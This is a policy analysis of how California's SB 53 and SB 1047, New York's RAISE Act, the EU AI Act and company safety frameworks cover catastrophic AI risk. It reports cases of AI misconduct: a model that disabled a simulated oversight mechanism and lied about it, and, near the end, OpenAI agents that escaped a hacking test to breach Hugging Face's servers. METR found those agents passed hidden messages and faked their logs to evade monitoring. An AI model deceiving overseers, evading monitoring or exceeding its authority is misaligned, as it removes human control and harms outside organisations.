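# Legal Coverage of Catastrophic AI Risks and the Role of Company Self-Governance

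## Catastrophic AI risk and the three kinds of rule that might cover it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, the collapse of services a country depends on, or a lasting loss of people's control over their own affairs. Discussion centres on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, or close to it. A general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. Only a few companies build the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

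Governments have begun to write rules for AI companies, and the companies have written rules for themselves. A rule that seems to cover a catastrophic risk can still miss it. The rule may not apply to the company, it may cover only certain harms, or nobody may have the power to enforce it. Whether a risk is covered therefore depends on both the risk and the kind of rule meant to address it.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

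The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using AI to help cause harm. Biological weapons are the standard example. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That same year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is harder to say how much this adds to the real danger, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult procedures, and researchers cannot freely run realistic experiments,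 which might break the law or weapons treaties. One study using harmless stand-in tasks found that AI without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone, but earlier studies had found little or no effect.

A malfunction is harm that nobody intended. Malfunctions range from an invented citation in a legal brief to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily stop it. In one laboratory experiment, researchers gave a model a goal to reach "at all costs", and the model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. To cause a catastrophe this way, a system would need the ability to defeat human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction is plausible. Others think systems will never acquire the necessary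 abilities, or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues judged that systems still lacked the abilities, but they used evidence published before December 2025. At least one relevant ability, attacking computer systems, has advanced since then. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own across major operating systems.

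Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, and they can arise without misuse or malfunction. The clearest example is the effect on jobs. Several studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Research in the United States and Denmark found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and economists disagree about the eventual outcome.

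The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. This can include harm from a weapon or a loss of control. A model that poses such a risk falls under the Act's heaviest duties.

### Sudden and long-term catastrophe

The release of an engineered pathogen is an event with a date, and investigators can count the victims and try to trace the cause. A long-term risk, by contrast, builds up over years or arises only from later, more capable systems.

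Bengio and colleagues distinguish "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, from "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes even though no system resists instructions. They also report an argument that small losses of individual judgement could add up across economic and political life until they pass some threshold. For instance, people whose skills had decayed might no longer be able to supervise AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities highly speculative, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure them.

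It is much easier to write a legal rule for an incident than for a slow change, because an incident is a specific event that a company can report and a court can judge. The technical safeguards that companies layer on their models may also do little about slow changes, since they mainly address accidents and misuse.

Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work. If they wait for firm evidence, they may act too late, and sudden leaps in capability could even make mitigation impossible, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and it bears on every argument about which kind of rule to use.

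### Statute, executive action and voluntary commitment

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agrees, and a public authority or a court can enforce it. A bill binds no one until it completes the legislative process. In the United States, both Congress and the states can legislate on AI, and a federal law can displace state law (preemption). Statutes are slow to make but also hard to undo, which is much of their value to anyone worried about risks that are years away.

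Executive action is what a president, governor or government agency does with powers they already have. An executive order is mostly an instruction to the government's own agencies. Whether an executive action binds a company depends on the legal power behind it. An export-control directive is binding, for example, but a company can decline an invitation to share a model with the government. Executive action can be very quick, and a successor can cancel an executive order by signing a new one.

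A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute required a company to make. Twenty leading AI companies made one together in May 2024, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies also make their own commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Many frameworks contain if-then promises, in which the company says it will add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

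Such promises can change what a company does. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's own policy. But self-governance also left Anthropic free to write that policy, decide how to apply it and amend it.

In practice the three kinds of rule mix, and American state laws usually combine them by requiring a company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The legislature sets the topics, the company writes the content, and a company that breaks its own policy also breaks the law. CSIS compared nine documents, including six state bills, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found that all nine call for a published safety framework. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks makes their promises binding without asking legislators to settle technical questions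 they may not understand. The weakness is that a company can set itself lenient thresholds, and the law will then hold it only to those.

The European Union combines the kinds of rule in another way. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

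Executive bodies also rely on companies' consent. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal office, evaluate models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### From the White House commitments to June 2026

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to test their products before release and share information about risks. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

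Between those two dates, California came close to enacting a much stricter law. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, and to some retrained versions of them. Before training began, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully and promptly, and write a safety and security protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and carry it out as written.

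Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This standard was separate from the company's own policy, so a developer could follow its protocol fully and still break the law.

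Scientists disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported it, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be warranted while Congress did nothing. But he objected to judging danger by a model's size. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.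 He wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The point about small models has some merit. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the compute threshold from 2027, but a newly trained model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, so a cheaper but dangerous one would have been exempt whatever the agency decided. The point about settings seems weaker for catastrophic risks, because a general chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if no hospital or bank has ever used it.

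Regulating models by size cannot have been the only problem with SB 1047, since the statute that Newsom signed a year later also uses a training compute threshold and adds a test of company revenue. The later statute imposes lighter duties. CSIS describes SB 1047's shutdown requirement as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains it. Supporters of SB 1047 thought that delaying regulation was itself dangerous. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

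In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. This lighter bill by the same senator was the first state statute aimed specifically at the development of frontier models. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which puts similar transparency and reporting duties on large developers. In June 2026 the Trump administration, until then set on deregulation, issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. That month it also used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

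### Six questions to ask of any rule

Whether a rule covers a given risk depends on the answers to six questions. SB 1047 never took effect, but it can serve as a worked example because its text contains answers to all six.

1. Whom does it reach? A rule may bind developers alone or other businesses as well, and it may start at training or only at release. SB 1047 also bound the operators of large computing clusters, who would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

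2. Which harms does it count? The "critical harms" in SB 1047 were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a loosely supervised AI that would be a serious crime in a human; and other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. Widespread job losses would hardly have fitted, and nor would a gradual surrender of decisions to machines.

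3. What must the company do? A company can satisfy a duty to publish a policy by publishing a poor one. A duty to take reasonable care, which SB 1047 contained, asks for more. The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

4. Who checks? It may be the company itself, an auditor or a public official. SB 1047 called for an independent audit every year from 2026. The developer would have hired the auditor, but the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted report.

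5. What follows a breach? SB 1047 allowed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million line that means $10 million, then $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

6. Can anyone stop a release? Under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but no official had to approve a model in advance. The developer's signed statement on the harms its model might cause was not due until 30 days after the first release.

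## Which companies, models and stages of development a law reaches

A frontier AI law may apply to a company based on how much computation it used in training, how much money it earns, or what its model can do. California, New York and the European Union all start with computation. Once a model exceeds the computation threshold, the developer's duties can also depend on whether it has released the model, whether it has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and where it does business.

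### Compute, revenue and capability thresholds

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models, its term for general-purpose models. Under the statute's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power, is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

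Because affiliates' revenue is included, a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large, while an independent laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing does not.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has the same compute and revenue tests as California's law. Governor Hochul negotiated the amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 included a cost test, under which the computing power used in training had to cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. That version also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models that learn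 from the outputs of a larger one. The amended text does not mention distillation. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower than California's and has no revenue test. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through secondary legislation, whereas changing California's figure takes a new statute.

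The federal test depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous only in biology would not meet it. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required agencies to develop a classified benchmark of these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to define that term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders cannot apply the test because the benchmark is classified.

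### Counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers now train a model in stages. They first train it to predict text (pretraining), then improve it through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Reinforcement learning can take a great deal of computation, so whether a law counts that computation can affect which models it covers.

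California and New York both add the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 8×10^25 operations for pretraining and another 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold even though neither stage does alone.

The EU count is wider because the Act's recitals include every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so a company could spend heavily on a large model that writes training data for a smaller one, and arguably count only the smaller model's training.

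None of these laws distinguishes between low-precision and high-precision arithmetic either. Chips can do low-precision operations much faster, so two companies could run the same chips for the same number of days at different precisions and report quite different total operations.

### Three developers

In this hypothetical example, three companies have each trained one model and released it in California, New York and the EU, and New York's law is in force.

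| Developer | California and New York | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3×10^26 operations, $20 billion revenue | All duties of a large frontier developer | All duties for systemic-risk models | No duty; may take part |
| B: 3×10^26 operations, $200 million revenue | Basic duties only | All duties for systemic-risk models | No duty; may take part |
| C: 8×10^25 operations, $20 billion revenue | None | All duties for systemic-risk models | No duty; may take part |

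Developer A must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. It must also report critical safety incidents.

Developer B has to report incidents too, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't need a safety framework, and its release report can be brief. The report, which the California State Assembly analysis calls a "high-level transparency report", covers matters such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. B doesn't have to disclose whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. The civil penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers, so B can't be fined under those provisions for breaching its duties.

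The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". B is small, but its model took as much computation as A's, so by the statute's own measure B is not behind the frontier. The revenue test spares B paperwork it might struggle to afford, but it also means that much less is known about a model that could be just as dangerous as A's.

Developer C has no duties under either state law, despite its $20 billion in revenue. In the EU, it has the same duties as A, because 8×10^25 is eight times the European threshold.

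Under the federal order, whether a model is a covered frontier model depends on how well it can attack computer systems, not on the numbers in the example. C's model might be covered and A's might not. Either company could decline to take part.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10^26 line

Developer C has real counterparts. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably less. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December.

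The figure seems to cover the same computation that the state laws count, though this isn't certain. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that it includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. But when a developer builds on one of its older models, the laws also count the run that trained the older model. An article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes the figure as computation per training run. If Anthropic left out the earlier runs behind some models, their legal totals would be higher.

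Anthropic's statement was about "most" models, and it did not name those above the 10^26 threshold. Vladimir Nesov thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. If one did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million.

That would not bring all its models under SB 53. The requirements for a safety framework, release reports and reports on internal use apply only to a company's *frontier models*. For other models, the company is "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents. Anthropic can still test these models and publish the results, but only as a voluntary commitment. The whistleblower protections cover more models, because that part of SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models in general. They therefore protect a frontier developer's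 employee who works on such risks and reports a danger from a smaller model.

A company with no model above the threshold would lose even that link to the statute. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. A law written for the most advanced developers would then not cover one of them.

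### Why compute tracks capability less well

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers can use Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate how much of the improvement in frontier models came from extra training compute and how much from better software.

If a level of capability takes C operations today and better methods divide that requirement by g each year, it will take C/g^t operations after t years. Nesov guessed that the methods that became available in 2026 cut the requirement by about a factor of three. If g is 3, developer A's level of capability, which takes 3×10^26 operations today, will take 10^26 in a year and about 3.3×10^25 in two. After one year, a new model as capable as A's would no longer exceed the state threshold.

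Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level. That would match the EU figure and cover developer C. But assuming the same threefold gain each year, a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of gains, so the threshold would have to keep falling.

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Legislature does not have to follow the recommendations.

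### Keeping compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can apply it before it has a model to test. The company knows roughly how much computing power it has set aside for a training run, so it can tell whether it will need a safety framework. The law also exempts the many businesses and researchers who train small models. The California Department of Technology's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, sets out what the statute requires the yearly review to consider, including whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

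Compute meets the first two criteria well but is harder to verify. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 low-precision operations. After the disclosure, he concluded that several were probably below 10^26. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, nobody outside the company can be sure which models near the threshold fall under the law.

A capability test measures dangerous abilities directly. It could cover a small model that is unusually good at designing pathogens, which was one of Governor Newsom's concerns when he vetoed SB 1047. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, and testers may fail to bring out everything it can do. A legislature would also have to choose the tests and keep replacing them as models improve. Developers can train for the tests if they are public, but cannot check whether the law covers their models if the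 tests are secret, as they are under the federal order.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories base voluntary limits on another measure, pretraining loss. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and a lower figure is better. It is available before reinforcement learning starts, so it could give early warning. Kaplan objected that it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Figures in 机器之心's account support this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss alone could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Kaplan also pointed out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas lowering a model's score on capability tests would require weakening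 the product or lying about the results.

A third approach is to regulate the company, with a law that covers every advanced model from any developer whose revenue or research budget exceeds a set amount, regardless of the resources used to train each model. Developer C could not avoid such a law by training efficiently. A revenue trigger would still miss Developer B and new laboratories in their first years. A trigger based on total research computing would cover more of them. It would also fit Kaplan's view that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, with much of it used for experiments and synthetic data. But it would be harder to audit, because a company would have to account for thousands of experiments as well as a few large training runs.

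Compute thresholds seem worth keeping as a way to decide which developers must check their models for danger, but not as proof that models below them are safe. The EU comes closest to this approach because the Commission can also designate models below its threshold. However, the Commission must first learn that such a model exists and have some evidence of what it can do.

### Training, internal use and release

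A company can use a powerful model for months without selling it. Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. It also reports that Anthropic was already using the November model internally. Internal use matters for catastrophic risk because a model helping to build its successors may have access to a company's code and computing clusters. Thieves could also steal the model's weights before the public knows it exists.

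Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, how it reviews safeguards before extensive internal use, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, a different schedule requires the state office's agreement.

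The public sees much less. A company must publish a release report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving an outside evaluator access does not count as deployment. The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so the state may know about a model that the public does not. If training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations, the company does not have to tell the state about it either.

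The EU Act is weaker on internal use. It generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Its recitals also exclude models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that writes most of a laboratory's code would be "essential" to the products containing that code.

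For a model that reaches the EU market, the developer's duties start before the model is released. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will be met, and must assess systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. A company may therefore owe duties while training a model it intends to sell, but may owe none for an equally capable model it keeps to itself.

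The federal scheme focuses on the release of models. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. They can also ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the order contains no rule for a model that never leaves the company.

### Open-weight models and foreign developers

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing the weights counts as deployment because it makes the model available for "modification" and "copying". A developer over the compute threshold therefore owes the same reports whether it publishes the weights or sells access through a website. New York defines deployment the same way, but exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The EU excuses open-source developers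 from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

These laws cover much less of what happens after a model is downloaded. Suppose a small firm takes developer A's model and cheaply fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards. Under the state laws, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the small firm has not. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For A's model, a third is 10^26 operations, far more than the firm would need. The small firm may therefore have no duties under any of these rules. Developer A keeps its own duties but cannot recall the copies.

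Foreign companies are easier to cover in the text of a law. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which on a plain reading includes a foreign model running on a server in Manhattan. SB 53 has no such clause, but its definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company is based. The EU Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and providers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there.

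Enforcement is harder. California's Attorney General has to sue in a court with jurisdiction over the company and, if the state wins, find a way to collect the money. A foreign company with customers and offices in California has a lot to lose by ignoring the law, but one that publishes weights from abroad and has no office, staff or paying customers in the state has much less to lose. Californians could also keep downloading its model whatever the court decided.

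## Which harms the law counts as catastrophic

Even a developer that meets every threshold in SB 53 has duties only for certain harms. Its safety framework must address "catastrophic risk", and it must report any "critical safety incident". The statute defines both phrases more narrowly than most people would. The EU AI Act's term, "systemic risk", is broader and vaguer.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

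In the enacted text, which AGORA archives, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property losses. It must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

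- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets the law's size threshold and involves one of the listed acts. Some summaries don't make clear that both are required. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for example, lists the number of victims and expert-level assistance as separate items, which makes the definition look broader than it is.

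Fifty-one serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold, even if nobody dies. A July 2025 draft set it at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Property includes intangible property, so destroying valuable data can count, but a fall in a company's share price does not, as Gluck notes in the January 2026 chart *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

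The statute doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material" or how soon it must arise to count as "foreseeable". Two companies could disagree about whether the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is material. A risk ten years away can qualify if the developer can foresee it and the harm would come in one incident.

The statute does not define "single incident" either. If AI agents (systems that pursue a goal without a person approving each step) broke into 200 hospitals in one night, a court would probably treat the break-ins as one incident. It might instead find 200 incidents if the agents broke into one hospital a week for nearly four years, in which case the losses would not be added together.

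The list of acts leaves out some very large harms. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to plan and carry out a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of data. If the criminal supervises the model at each stage and it never escapes anyone's control, the harm seems to fall outside the definition. Accidents can fall outside it too. If a model that manages a hospital's drug orders makes an error that kills 60 people, it has not helped with a weapon or evaded control, and a human who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder or assault.

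There are also three express exclusions, which the Legislature added in late amendments, according to the California State Assembly:

- Information does not count if it is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This could cause disputes about biological weapons. A developer might argue that every fact its model gave an attacker was in a published paper, and the state might answer that no paper contained the assembled and corrected instructions.
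- Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, however much harm it does.
- Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it.

### When an event becomes a critical safety incident

A catastrophic risk is something that might happen. A critical safety incident is an event that has already happened, and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

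- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

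Only the item on deception covers incidents that have not yet caused harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. After a theft or a loss of control, a single injury is enough to require a report, but if the only harm is to property, the damage must exceed $1 billion.

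Earlier versions of the bill covered more. A California State Senate press release gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of incidents that companies would have to report, and it did not mention injuries. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called the final standard a "high bar", significantly higher than in earlier drafts. They expected it to reduce the burden on companies, but warned that governments might find it harder to deal with future harms if companies shared less information.

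### New York's copy and the EU's broader term

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law, according to Gluck. Earlier language in the New York bill would have required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor" in it. The amendments dropped both tests, so the state has less to prove about causation. Gluck's chart includes "loss of property" among the results that make a loss of control reportable, but that part of California's statute doesn't contain those words.

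Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that build on the model. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

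The Code of Practice makes this more concrete. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks for every model the Act classes as posing systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do;
- loss of control, meaning that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

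Unlike SB 53, the Code covers a cyberattack that a human directs with a model's help. It also lists possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-improvement and models that create or improve other AI models on their own.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. But the company is the first to judge whether its model poses any of them.

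The Act uses the term "serious incident" for events that have already happened. The term includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment, even if no one is injured.

### Four scenarios

The table assumes that the developer and its model fall under each law.

| Scenario | Catastrophic risk in California and New York? | Critical safety incident there? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
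|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker releases a pathogen and 10,000 people die | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help that was not publicly available | Yes, on the same condition | Yes; the Code names it |
| AI agents break into other firms' systems, causing $50 million in losses and no injuries | Only if a much larger incident was foreseeable | No, unless the deception item applies | Probably, as cyber offence or loss of control |
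| A developer's model speeds up work on its successors, with no incident so far | Not in itself | No | Yes, as a source of loss of control |
| Human decision-making passes to AI over twenty years | No | No | Arguable |

Legislators had the pathogen case in mind. Even so, somebody would have to show that the model helped, probably from the attacker's conversations with it, and that the help made a material difference. The state definitions also require a weapon. Unlike the Code, which covers accidents, they would probably not apply if the pathogen had leaked from a legitimate laboratory that used the model for research.

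The agents caused $50 million in losses, a twentieth of the state threshold. The developer may still have had to plan for such an attack, because agents that can break into a few firms might foreseeably break into hundreds at once. So the danger can count as a catastrophic risk beforehand even if the attack that follows is too small to report. In the EU, the same losses would probably count as serious harm to property.

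In the case of the self-accelerating developer, the state definitions cover an incident that might eventually result, but not the speed of the research. A large developer's framework must still cover internal use. But if the developer concludes that no qualifying incident is foreseeable, the definition does not treat faster progress as a danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research, among the challenges California has yet to address. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that bills introduced there in December 2026 would address it directly. The text of the EU Code already covers recursive self-improvement, though the Act may not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

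### The agents that hacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been running an internal test of the models' hacking ability, and the models searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test only days later.

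Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It also reported that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Reuters had linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is clear for three of the four kinds of reportable incident. The items on stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. There were also no reports of damage approaching $1 billion.

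The item on deception is harder to dismiss. The evaluation group METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, apparently to defeat monitoring. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not seem to apply, although KQED wrote that it expressly does. The better argument for the state's position is that the deception did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". That is also debatable, since hundreds of agents had just attacked an outside company without being told to.

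METR published its report in late August, after Snow had spoken. The Office of Emergency Services later defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that the statute "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

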